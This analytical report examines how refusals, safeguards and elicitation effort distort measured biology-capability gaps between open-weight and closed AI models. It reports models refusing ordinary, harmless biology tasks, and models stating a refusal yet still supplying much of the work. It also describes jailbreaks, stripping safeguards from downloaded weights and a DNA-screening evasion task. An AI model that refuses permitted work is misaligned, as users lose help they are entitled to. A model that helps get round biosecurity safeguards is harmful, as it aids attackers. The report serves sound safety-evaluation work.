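# Comparing the biological capabilities of open and closed AI models when they are not tested in the same way

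## What is being compared, and why does the test setup matter?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are released in two forms. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude, stays on its developer's servers, and people can use it only through the developer's products or programming interface. An open-weight model, or "open model", has parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) that anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include GLM, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the DeepSeek and Kimi models.

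Open and closed AI models can both answer hard questions about biology, including questions about the laboratory skills needed to make a dangerous virus. Governments, developers and independent testers therefore want to know how far the open models trail. They give both kinds of model the same standard test, or benchmark. The measured gap is the closed model's score minus the open model's score in a given test setup. Some evaluators also express the gap as a lag, the number of months between the release of a closed model and the release of the later open model that matches it. Both figures depend on how the testers prepared each model for the test, and testers seldom prepare both in the same way.

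### Safeguards inside the model and around it

Most developers try to stop their models from helping with biological weapons, so the models decline some requests. In this report, a refusal is any declined request, whichever part of the system stopped it.

Model-level safeguards are refusal behaviour that the developer has trained into the model's parameters, so they come with every copy. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and the copy still refused most openly malicious hacking requests. However, anyone who holds a copy can alter it, and CAISI notes that users who host an open model themselves can bypass its safeguards.

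System-level safeguards are the filters and routing that a provider runs around the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the larger GPT-5.6 models run alongside classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can halt an unsafe answer while the model is still producing it. These safeguards don't come with a downloaded open model. Z.ai can filter its own hosted service, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that this protection disappears once someone runs the model on their own hardware.

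Some providers use a fallback that sends blocked requests to a less capable model. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead lets users choose whether to retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model. A tester who overlooks a fallback may attribute the weaker model's answer to the stronger one.

Developers also keep helpful-only variants, which are trained to comply with nearly all requests and reserved for internal or trusted testing. The biosecurity research group SecureBio calls these variants "railfree" in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, for which it tested both the launch version and the railfree variant of GPT-5.6 Sol. On a task about evading the checks that DNA sellers run on orders, the launch version refused outright, while the railfree variant set a new high score.

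### Getting the best out of a model

A score can understate what a model can do because the model refuses some requests or because elicitation is weak. Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model's best performance, including writing prompts, providing tools and a computing budget, and sometimes giving the model extra training. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) tried several versions of their prompts for *ABC-Bench* and found that the methodological hints that had raised earlier models' scores did not help later models, which did better with a simpler prompt.

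Much of the elicitation effort in newer tests goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. In one task from Liu and colleagues, the scaffold lets a model write a script for a laboratory robot, run it in a simulator, read the error message and fix the script before submitting it.

A model's latent capability is the score it would reach with no refusals and strong elicitation. Nobody observes it directly, and test results usually underestimate it.

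### Tests of knowledge

Biosecurity evaluators cite the Virology Capabilities Test more than any other question set. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published it in April 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), 57 virologists helped develop its 322 multiple-choice questions, many of which combine text with an image. A typical question presents a practical lab problem, often one the contributing expert had run into, and the writers tried to pick problems that a web search would not solve. The test leaves out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material.

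Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-fields. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in April 2025. A year later, SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biology filter switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the newest figure, about 61%, again with the filters off and any refused questions left out of the average. SecureBio has since built similar tests of general molecular biology and of work on high-concern human pathogens, and World Class Bio, a set of 96 open-ended questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have.

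LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, uses multiple-choice questions to test ordinary biology research skills: reading figures, finding facts in papers and databases, manipulating DNA sequences, planning a cloning experiment and spotting an error planted in a protocol. Models have come close to the maximum score on several of these parts. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with more than 1,900 harder tasks, most of which are not multiple choice, and accuracy fell by 26% to 46% depending on the model and the kind of task.

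GPQA is a broader set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and some evaluators report its biology part separately. Leading models now score close to the maximum, which can hide differences between them. On the "Diamond" subset, which covers all three sciences, CAISI found that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, while the closed models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 90.9% and 95.5%, with errors of up to two points either way. GLM-5.2 was therefore level with one leading closed model and about four points behind another. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting software in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. PortBench doesn't test biology, but the larger gap suggests that similar scores on an easy test are not good evidence of similar ability in general. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks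 for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), found that many dual-use biology tasks (those with both beneficial and harmful applications) are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, rate the Virology Capabilities Test well above LAB-Bench because it tests tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is seldom written down. LAB-Bench's planted errors may not resemble real ones, and a person in a laboratory could look up the correct protocol. Ho and Berg consider a poor score on the virology test good evidence that a model adds little risk, but they find a good score ambiguous because no question set measures manual skill or access to a working laboratory. AI Frontiers goes further and treats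 the virology score as a reasonable proxy for useful ability. This disagreement matters less when comparing two models, because the same limits apply to both, but it matters a good deal when judging what a ten-point gap means in practice.

### Tests of doing

Agent tests give a model software and a goal, and grade what it produces. ABC-Bench has three tasks: designing DNA fragments that will join into a longer sequence, designing fragments that would evade the screening of DNA orders, and writing the robot script mentioned above. Biologists with at least two years of Python experience and a PhD or equivalent experience had up to five hours per task and averaged 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 out of 1. The open model Kimi K2.5 scored 0.75, 0.44 and 0.73. The grading gives partial credit, so 0.75 does not mean three in four attempts succeeded.

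These margins over human experts probably make the models look better than they are. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that all three tasks are largely coding problems, whereas a working biologist would use a dedicated design program or work by hand, and some of the experts lost marks to programming errors. The robot task has some support from a real laboratory test, in which OpenAI's o4-mini wrote scripts for a robot, a human assistant passed any error messages back to the model, and all three attempts assembled the DNA correctly. ABC-Bench does not test most of the other steps needed to produce a pathogen.

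ABLE tests whether a model can choose and operate specialist software for protein design. The model plans a project and then works through eight more steps, including finding a protein's structure, proposing altered versions with a program called ProteinMPNN, and choosing the best candidates from the output of AlphaFold 3, which predicts a protein's shape. The answer key for the last step is a fixed list of best candidates, and nobody makes the protein. Refusals make ABLE hard to use for comparisons. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (a BAIM is a biological AI model), three of the six frontier models refused every task.

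### How the two kinds usually meet

Evaluators typically test the closed model either with its refusals in place or as a special version that the public cannot get. They test the open model either as downloaded or after extra training. The combination they choose affects the measured gap, so the same two models can yield several gaps.

Liu and colleagues ran the closed models with their safeguards active. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at the screening task, while the open model, Kimi K2.5, refused about 1%. Those two closed models therefore have no score on the task to compare with Kimi's. If an evaluator counted the refusals as zeros, Kimi would score far higher than both.

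CAISI came nearer to equal treatment. For its capability tests, it used versions of the closed models with the providers' filters off, ran GLM-5.2 as downloaded, and left every model's trained refusals in place. For its safeguard tests, it turned the closed models' filters back on to match what the public gets. Still, the capability figures compare an open model that anyone can download with closed versions that ordinary customers can't get, and they don't cover the open model with its trained refusals removed.

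In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025), OpenAI researchers tried to make their own open model, gpt-oss, as capable as they could in biology by giving it additional training on tasks related to threat creation, with web browsing. It still scored below OpenAI's closed model o3. Giving only the open model extra training tends to narrow the gap, so a gap that remains is more convincing than one measured without that training.

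One small test shows how much the setup can affect the result. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Bede Constantinides and the molecular biologist Joshua Quick gave several models one research question about a method for removing human cells from clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Quick graded the older Claude Opus 5 at 75%, and the open models, which all answered, at between 60% and 85%. If the refusal is scored as zero, the newest closed model trails every open one by at least 60 points. That gap reflects the responses the two researchers got that day, but it is a poor estimate of what Opus 5.5 knows about cell membranes. With only one question and one grader, the test also gives no basis for ranking the models that did answer.

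### Why the size of the gap matters

Safeguards on a closed model protect the public only to the extent that a would-be attacker has no good substitute. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, SecureBio tested 52 models on 542 expert-written prompts, some dangerous and some harmless, and recorded what each model refused. The most cautious closed models refused nearly all the dangerous prompts, while the best open model refused fewer than half. SecureBio estimates that closed models lead in capability by around four months, and concludes that even the most robust closed-model safeguards offer little practical security if capable and permissive open models are freely available. An open substitute can also be cheap. In the bede.im trial, one open model's complete answer, graded at 85%, cost five cents through a commercial hosting service.

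If the open models are far behind, the same safeguards give governments and developers time to prepare. AI Frontiers argues that restricting access to expert-level virology help lowers the chance of an attack while governments make rapid-response plans and stockpile protective equipment. Developers also need the time because, according to the same source, building and testing good filters can take months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly treats the lag in hacking capabilities as time to act before today's best capabilities might become available without the same safeguards.

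Both arguments assume that a higher-scoring model would give an attacker more real help. If the sceptics Ho and Berg describe are right that hands-on skill and laboratory access are the true obstacles, a twenty-point lead on a virology test may matter little, whichever model has it. Ho and Berg think the sceptics somewhat overstate their case, but that existing tests cannot settle the question.

Developers act on these comparisons. OpenAI says it decided to release gpt-oss partly because a specially trained version performed below o3 and was only marginally ahead of other open models in biology. A company can tighten the filters on a closed model after release, but it cannot recall an open one. A comparison that makes an open model look weaker than it is can therefore lead to a mistake that nobody can reverse.

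## Which gap is the question about?

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, it needed to know what the model could do if someone retrained it. That result doesn't help a biologist choosing an assistant for data analysis, who needs to know how the model will respond when she types in her question. Both are asking how an open model compares with a closed one, but for the same two models, the open one can be ahead in one comparison and behind in the other.

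A test score can represent any of three quantities: what an ordinary user gets from the deployed model, what a persistent user gets by prompting alone, or the model's latent capability. Evaluators often publish one and readers mistake it for another.

### The ordinary user

An ordinary user has the public version of a model, with every safeguard on, and gives up after a refusal or two. Refusals do not help this user, so a score that describes their experience has to count them as wrong answers. SecureBio says its refusal-corrected scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, which leave out refused questions, do not describe the help available to people using the public version.

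A benign researcher choosing a model needs to know the gap an ordinary user would see, which seems to favour closed models on routine biomedical analysis. *BioStudyBench* (2026) has 25 tasks based on biomedical studies that appeared after the models' training data ended. Given data and tools, the four closed models passed 89% on average and the four open ones 70%. The best open model, GLM 5.3, passed 81%, more than the closed GPT-6 Luna (75%) but less than the other three closed models, all above 93%.

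Claude Opus 5.5 was one of those three, and was also the model that refused to answer in the bede.im trial. Constantinides finds Claude's filters erratic, reporting that in the same week Opus refused test prompts about DNA structure and freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. Based on the BioStudyBench pass rates, Opus 5.5 would lose its lead over GLM 5.3 if it refused about one task in eight, assuming that its refusals fell at random and GLM refused nothing. This calculation counts every refusal as a failure, but a researcher who keeps an open model in reserve can give it the refused task and lose only some time and quality. For her the useful comparison is between a closed model with an open backup and an open model alone.

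### The persistent user

A persistent user rewords refused requests and borrows other people's jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals), but cannot alter the model itself. To judge how well a safeguard works, a developer has to estimate how much help this user eventually gets from the model, and the ordinary user's score is a poor guide to that.

In SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, every version with production safeguards refused every request on the task about evading DNA-order screening. With the system-level filters off, an early version refused only 2.1%, although earlier pre-release models in the same condition had refused everything. Ordinary users would have noticed no difference, but anyone who got past the filters would rarely have been refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request on the task even with the filters off.

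The persistent user's score depends on patience and skill, so evaluators can only estimate a lower and an upper bound. For the lower bound, they try known jailbreaks. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2 in hacking and biology and found that jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed, so a jailbroken answer may not be the model's best. CAISI's biology questions measured only compliance and detail, not whether the answers were right. For the upper bound, evaluators can use a helpful-only variant, as OpenAI did with o3 to estimate the most an adversary could extract from a closed model by prompting. This is a sensible upper bound, but probably a generous one. If real attackers get less from o3, comparing a new open model against this bound understates what the new model would add for them.

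Prompting results are less informative about an open model, because its users can do more than prompt it. For that reason, CAISI calls its figures for open models a lower bound.

### Latent capability

Latent capability matters once a model's parameters, or weights, leave the developer's control through release or theft. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) argue that testers who want an upper bound on risk should use versions whose abilities no safeguard is suppressing, since people who hold the weights can easily remove the safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI first measures the full extent of a model's abilities, then separately judges how likely severe harm is with the safeguards in place.

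A latent score has to be compared with a baseline, and the choice of baseline changes the conclusion. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. For gpt-oss, OpenAI gave extra weight to a comparison with the open and closed models people could already use. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a forum essay from mid-2025, assumes a world where no open model can help amateurs make bioweapons and closed models are well guarded. It estimates, with great uncertainty, that releasing open models with that ability would cause roughly 100,000 expected deaths a year, though its author suspects that the benefits to AI safety research are larger still. If people have already downloaded a comparable open model, releasing another presumably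 does much less extra harm.

### How shortfalls move the measured gap

Call the difference between a model's latent capability and its measured score its shortfall. Each measured score is then the latent score minus the shortfall, and subtracting the open model's score from the closed model's gives:

measured gap = latent gap − closed model's shortfall + open model's shortfall

Refusals are usually the largest part of the closed model's shortfall, and they shrink the measured gap or turn it negative. Weak elicitation is usually the largest part of the open model's shortfall, and it widens the gap. Both problems can affect either model. Weak elicitation can hide much of a model's capability. Shah and colleagues cite a hacking benchmark on which tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques improved performance by up to 20 times. A shortfall can also be negative, if a model saw the questions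 during training or the testers tuned their prompts on the same questions they used for the reported results.

An invented example shows how much the test setup alone can change the result. Suppose a closed model has a latent score of 70 out of 100 on a biology test but refuses 40% of the questions at random. If the grader marks refusals wrong, the model scores 42, which is 28 points below its latent score. An open model scores 50 as released, which is 10 points below its latent score, and reaches its latent score of 60 when fully elicited. The latent gap between the two models is 10 points in every setup.

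| Closed model | Open model | Scores | Measured gap | Latent gap − closed shortfall + open shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without refusals | As released | 70 and 50 | +20 | 10 − 0 + 10 |
| Without refusals | Fully elicited | 70 and 60 | +10 | 10 − 0 + 0 |
| As deployed | As released | 42 and 50 | −8 | 10 − 28 + 10 |
| As deployed | Fully elicited | 42 and 60 | −18 | 10 − 28 + 0 |

All four gaps are accurate, and which one is relevant depends on the question. For a benign researcher, it is −8. For a government worried about theft of the closed model's weights, it is +10, the most a thief could gain over the best use of the open model. For someone deciding whether to release the open model, it is −18, because a misuser whom the closed model refuses to help would gain 18 points from the release if no other open model is as good. The +20 setup is the easiest to run with a developer's cooperation,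 and CAISI's capability tests come close to it, although CAISI left the trained refusals on. This setup overstates the latent gap by however much capability the testers failed to elicit from the open model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation behind it is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

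The safeguard in the example lowers the closed model's score by 28 points, but a misuser can lose less than that by switching to the open model. One who can fully elicit the open model gets 60, only 10 points less than the closed model would give without its safeguard. One who can only run the open model as released gets 50, a loss of 20 points. If persistent prompting lifts the closed model's score above the open one's, the safeguard reduces the misuser's score by even less. OpenAI's rules include a version of this reasoning. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and that its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's.

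The refusal-corrected score matches the latent score when refusals fall at random. Suppose a closed model knows the answers to 70 of a test's 100 questions and refuses 40. If the refusals are random, it will on average get 42 of the remaining 60 right, which is 70%. But real filters react to subject matter, and the questions they block may be harder or easier than the rest. If all 40 refused questions come from the 70 it knows, it gets 30 of 60 right and its refusal-corrected score is 50%. If they include all 30 it would have got wrong, it gets all 60 right and scores 100%.

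*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) estimates a model's effective dangerous capability as in the example, by multiplying the share of dangerous requests the model complies with by its accuracy on a proxy test. It defines the "safety gap" as the difference in this estimate between a production-ready model and the same model with safeguards removed. For the invented closed model, the estimate is 0.6 × 70 = 42 and the safety gap is 70 − 42 = 28. Because the two factors come from separate sets of questions, multiplying them assumes that whether the model refuses a question is unrelated to whether it knows the answer.

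Publishing a model's capability and its compliance with dangerous requests separately is safer than publishing the two multiplied together. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) makes this case with a chemistry test. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both reached 70% to 75% accuracy, but o1 complied with 10% to 15% of dangerous requests and GPT-4o with half. Accuracy alone would make the models look equal, and compliance alone would make GPT-4o look several times more dangerous.

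### What should "equal" elicitation mean?

If two models' scores fall short of their latent capabilities by the same amount, the measured gap equals the latent gap, even when both scores are far too low. To test the latent gap fairly, evaluators therefore try to make the shortfalls equal. Nobody can observe a shortfall, so they equalise something they can observe and hope that this makes the shortfalls equal too.

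Most comparisons equalise effort by giving each model the same scaffold, number of attempts and hours of work on prompts. Other people can check and repeat such a test, and testers can't work harder on the model they expect to win. AISI took roughly this approach for hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, limiting every model to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) per attempt. It did no special tuning for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

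When the aim is to find each model's best performance, equal effort means fitting the prompt to each model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, separates grading from prompting. Testers should always grade every model's answers in the same way, but a badly suited prompt reveals little about what a model could do with a better one. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it, which is enough to change the order of closely matched models.

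Even the same amount of tuning can leave unequal shortfalls, because models respond to it differently, as they did to the hints in ABC-Bench. Equal effort is still the most defensible rule for estimating the latent gap, mainly because the alternatives are suited to other questions.

There is a strong case for comparing models at equal cost when the user pays for them. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run of AISI's longest hacking exercise cost about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Giving each model the same number of tokens therefore meant spending up to 70 times as much on the closed models as on the open ones.

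The bede.im trial shows the same thing on a smaller scale. The open models had settings for how long to reason before answering. At "high", the setting Claude Opus 5 also used, Opus 5 tied with or beat every open model. Three open models, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.3, also offered "max". At that setting, all three matched or beat Opus 5, and each answer cost less than half as much as Claude's. DeepSeek's grade rose from 60% to 85% for one extra cent. This is only an anecdote, and "high" may not mean the same thing to two developers, but which side led did depend on whether the comparison held the setting or the budget fixed.

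Money is a worse measure for misuse. Seventy attempts help a hacker, who can see at once which one got in. They help much less with a laboratory protocol, because someone has to do the bench work to find out which one is right. Prices also change, and different hosts charge different amounts for the same open model. Extra training further complicates cost comparisons, since it costs a lot once and almost nothing per question afterwards.

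The remaining option is to match elicitation to what a realistic misuser would do with each model. Shah and colleagues define elicitation this way, as finding the score a model would reach with about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out. For decisions about risk, no other standard seems adequate, but it is hard to apply because testers have to specify who the misuser is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's policy 75% on whether its elicitation was thorough enough to match that of likely attackers. The policy tied its effort to attackers' resources, and the reviewers wanted more detail on those resources. METR (2025), an independent evaluator that reviewed the gpt-oss tests, likewise asked OpenAI to specify the computing power, expertise and data it assumed a low-resource attacker would have, and OpenAI did so.

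Matching the tests to what misusers can do means treating the two models differently, whoever the misuser is. Misusers can modify an open model but not a closed one, so the open model should get extra training and the closed model should get only persistent prompting. This setup gives −18 in the example. The objection is that this number compares two kinds of access rather than two models. A reader who takes it as a measure of each developer's technology will conclude that the open developer has overtaken the closed one, when it is 10 points behind.

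The objection is right about the label, but I think the comparison is still useful for release decisions. Those decisions depend on what people will be able to do afterwards, and access is part of that. A more serious problem is that a test matched to the access outsiders have today misses two ways people may be able to modify closed models. Someone who steals a closed model's weights can modify it as freely as an open one, and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that determined states could probably steal them. Some developers also let customers fine-tune closed models through an interface, which Shah and colleagues consider much harder to police than ordinary prompting.

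*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that evaluators can probably outdo amateurs at getting capabilities out of a model, but may not match a state. This is somewhat reassuring in biology, where OpenAI's "High" threshold concerns novices. Shah and colleagues add that testers can always find some further improvement in elicitation. They think it would be too conservative to outspend the attacker every time, and leave open how much is enough. For open models I would lean towards the conservative side, because techniques developed by 2028 will work on weights released in 2026.

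Another reason to lean that way is that a novice who downloads an open model can start from a version that someone else has already modified. METR notes that OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker left out cases such as a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss for its own research and then publishes the result. A novice could then benefit from the start-up's elicitation without repeating it. A test matched to the novice's own skill and budget would miss this, so the realistic benchmark for an open model is the most capable group likely to modify it and share the copy.

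## How do refusals change a closed model's score?

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public and more restricted configuration of a model called Mythos 5. When Vals AI, a benchmarking company, tested it on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 refused so many that Vals AI had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer in its place. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a combined score of 93.18%. Vals AI also calculated a score that counted every refusal as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives that score as 55.56%, which moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

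The open model GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on the same set when CAISI tested it, so Fable 5 is either about level with GLM-5.2 or 36 points behind, depending on how the tester scores refusals.

### Four ways to score a refusal

A tester who gets a refusal can mark it wrong, leave the question out, ask again, or accept an answer from a fallback model. In each case the tester is guessing, openly or not, how the model would have done on the questions it refused.

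Call the share of questions refused r, the model's accuracy on the questions it answered a, and the accuracy it would have had on the refused questions x. The score it would have got by answering everything, its full score, is then:

full score = (1 − r) × a + r × x

Poor prompts or tools can still keep the full score below latent capability, but refusals no longer affect it. Nobody observes x, so each scoring rule replaces it with something else.

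| Rule | What stands in for x | Error compared with the full score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark refusals wrong | 0 | Too low by r × x |
| Leave refused questions out | a | Too high if the refused questions are harder than the rest, too low if they are easier; the size is r × (a − x) |
| Ask again | The model's real accuracy, on questions it eventually answers | Depends on the rule for questions it still refuses |
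| Use a fallback model's answer | The fallback model's accuracy, b | Too low by r × (x − b) when the fallback is weaker |

When two models refuse equally often, marking refusals as wrong lowers the stronger model's score more. If each refuses 10% of a test, a model that would have got 90% of those questions right loses nine percentage points, and one that would have got 30% right loses three. This shrinks the gap between a strong and a weak closed model with the same filter, but the rule still suits a tester who wants to know what an ordinary user can get from the model.

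The refusal-corrected score, which SecureBio uses for its knowledge tests, is exact only when a equals x, and there is good reason to doubt that they are equal in biology. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, found that Claude Fable 5.1 almost always refused tasks on pathogen biology and never refused tasks on model organisms such as zebrafish and mice. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) gave four Claude models protein-design requests about harmless human proteins. The models refused 10% of the requests to predict a structure and 84% of the requests to design an enzyme. If a model is better at predicting structures than at designing enzymes, leaving out its refusals makes its score too high.

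Repeating a refused prompt helps only if refusals are partly random, and for some models they aren't. Weidener and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on the same 141 prompts, five times each, and the two versions agreed on whether to refuse in all but 6 of 703 matched runs. Repeating the prompts would have changed very little. Rewording them might change more, but then the open and closed models are no longer answering the same question, and the closed model's score reflects what a persistent user could get. Retries also favour the closed model if testers keep its best answer instead of its first. They cost money too, since Anthropic charges for requests its biology filter blocks, even if the model has not yet produced any output, according to a company help page.

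A fallback score describes what customers get from an app that switches models automatically. It usually underestimates the stronger model's ability. On the blocked topics, using it means comparing the open model with the closed developer's older model.

### How wrong can a refusal-corrected score be?

If a model refuses a share r of the questions and has accuracy a on the rest, its full score lies between (1 − r) × a, if it would have got every refused question wrong, and (1 − r) × a + r, if it would have got every one right. The width of this range is r.

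SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 has several examples of how refusals change a score. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to two pre-release versions of the model for a week in April 2026. OpenAI had switched off the biology filter on its API, but the refusals trained into the model remained. SecureBio ran the newer version on its four knowledge tests.

On World Class Bio, the checkpoint refused 4.9% of the questions and scored 53.2% on the rest. Three earlier OpenAI models had higher refusal-corrected scores, but each refused about 16% of the questions.

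| Model on World Class Bio | Refused | Refusal-corrected score | Possible full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 checkpoint | 4.9% | 53.2% | 51–55% |
| GPT-5.4 | about 16% | 57.2% | 48–64% |
| GPT-5.2 | about 16% | 56.2% | 47–63% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | about 16% | 63.2% | 53–69% |

GPT-5.4 leads the GPT-5.5 checkpoint by four points on refusal-corrected scores, but its score if it had refused nothing could be above or below the checkpoint's 53.2%. The two would tie if GPT-5.4 could correctly answer 32% of the questions it refused. It got 57% of the others right, so the checkpoint would come out ahead only if the refused questions were a good deal harder. That is possible, but it is more likely that GPT-5.5 was no improvement on GPT-5.4 on this test. SecureBio gives GPT-5.4's score a margin of one point either way, which covers variation between runs. The uncertainty from refusals is about eight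 times as large.

The ranges are much wider on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work on high-concern pathogens. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint refused almost nothing and scored 64.7%. Only GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 had higher refusal-corrected scores. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions, so its full score could be anywhere from about 42% to more than 77%. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90%, so its range is more than 90 points wide. Opus 4 also had a higher refusal-corrected score than the checkpoint on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, where it refused over half the questions and the checkpoint scored 56.2% with no refusals.

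Opus 4 is much older than GPT-5.5, so it would be surprising if it knew more about pathogens. More probably, the few questions it answered were easier. If so, the error in refusal-corrected scores favours the models that refuse most. SecureBio warns about this by fading the chart points of models that refused more than 25% of questions and adding a warning sign above 90%. However, a model that refused 16% gets a solid point, and on World Class Bio that many refusals left the order of two models uncertain.

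Testers can often narrow the range. On a multiple-choice test, they can set the low end by assuming the model would have scored at chance, not zero, on the questions it refused. They can also check how a model that answered every question did on the refused ones. If it did no worse on them than on the rest, the refused questions probably aren't unusual. Open models refuse less in most tests, so a comparison of open and closed models often already includes such a model.

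Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long computer tasks, allows a rough check of this kind. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled by itself. GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of those same tasks and 24.0% of all tasks, which suggests that the tasks Fable 5 did not handle by itself were about as hard for GPT-5.5 as the others. The check is imperfect because a task can be easy for one model and hard for another, but it is better than assuming without checking that x equals a.

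No such check works when the closed model answers almost nothing. LatchBio ran Fable 5.1 on the day of its release, in September 2026, and it answered only 7 of 100 tasks on a benchmark called TxBench-PP. Even if all 7 answers were correct, its score on the full benchmark could be anywhere from 7% to 100%. LatchBio compared individual answers from Fable 5.1 and the older Claude Opus 5, without trying to quantify the overall difference between the models. It found that Fable 5.1 avoided several statistical mistakes that Opus 5 made, such as treating repeated samples from the same person as independent.

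### Refusals that contain an answer

All of these rules depend on the tester recognising a refusal, which can be hard, as SecureBio's agent tests of GPT-5.5 show. On ABC-Bench, the checkpoint matched or beat GPT-5.4 on all three tasks but set no record on any. It refused, wholly or in part, in 23% of its attempts at the DNA-screening task, but in most of those it still submitted a partly correct answer. SecureBio published ABC-Bench results both with refusals scored as zeros and with refused attempts left out.

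Refusals were less clear-cut in ABLE, the protein-design test. In every run of the planning task, the checkpoint refused, but it then often searched the web and proposed an "alternative" plan that met many of the marking criteria for the original one. When asked to choose design software, it declined to recommend a program for the stated goal but then listed suitable programs in general terms. In some runs of a third task, it clearly refused but kept using its tools until it had finished part or all of the work.

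SecureBio calculates refusal-corrected accuracy on ABLE by excluding every run that contains a refusal statement, whatever the model did afterwards. Every planning run contained one, so the planning task has no corrected score, although its raw score is above zero. SecureBio judged the checkpoint about level with other leading models after correction, but too few runs remained for firm conclusions.

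When a model states a refusal but still hands in work, I would rather testers grade the work and record the refusal separately. Dropping the run or scoring it as zero ignores help that a user would have received. It would also make an open model that answers the same task without a disclaimer look further ahead of the closed model than it is.

Partial answers will probably become more common, because developers now train models to give them. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved from hard refusals towards what it calls "safe-completions". It argued that a simple choice between answering fully and refusing works badly for dual-use subjects such as biology, where a model can often give a safe, high-level answer.

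Graders classify partial answers differently. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes SecureBio's refusal test, in which three models voted on whether each response contained the specific information requested. A partial answer with warnings counted as an answer, and generic information on a neighbouring topic counted as a refusal. Under that rule, many of the GPT-5.5 checkpoint's refusals on ABLE would probably count as answers. Weidener and colleagues used a five-step scale from full compliance to no response. Across their 19 models, 30% of responses were direct or indirect refusals, or 47% if partial and empty answers are included. On the riskiest prompts, nine of the 18 leading models tended to hedge and then help, which a simple refusal rate would not show.

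Refusals also interfere with human judgement. Three SecureBio biologists spent about 22 hours questioning the GPT-5.5 checkpoints by hand. They were impressed by the models' reasoning but found it difficult to compare the checkpoints directly with GPT-5.4, which had different safeguards.

### Whose answers are in the score?

Vals AI's two figures for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond also give a rough estimate of how often the model refused. Assuming they come from the same run, Opus 4.8 contributed the 37.6-point difference, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the questions. CAISI measured Opus 4.8 at 90.9% on this set. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on the refused questions, Fable 5 refused about 41% of the set and got about 95% of the other questions right.

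With 41% refused, Fable 5's full score could be anywhere from 56% to 97%. Random guessing on the refused questions, which have four options each, would raise the lower end to about 66%. But Fable 5 is the stronger model and is unlikely to do much worse than Opus 4.8 on the same science questions, so its full score is probably close to the 93% that Vals AI reported with fallback. GPQA is an easy case because both models score near the maximum, so it hardly matters which of them answers.

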